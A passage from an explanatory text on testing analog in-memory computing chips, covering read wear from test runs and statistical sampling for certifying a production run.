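Testing also uses up reads. Five runs of 10,000 images make 51 million reads of the busiest devices, which is only 0.05 per cent of the allowance here. In Shim and colleagues' simulation, however, a network of resistive cells kept its full accuracy for 20 million reads at 0.3 V, less than half the number this test needs. For a chip with cells like those, the inspector would need a smaller test, perhaps a few hundred of the low-confidence images that Spyrou and colleagues describe.

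All this covers a single chip. A regulator who approves a digital model approves every exact copy of it, but each analog chip holds its own imperfect copy and drifts in its own way. The manufacturer could certify a whole production run by testing a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen chips all stay within the limits for a year, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the run would do so. Raising that share to 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 chips without a failure. A buyer would still have to test their own chip to know whether it stays within the limits.
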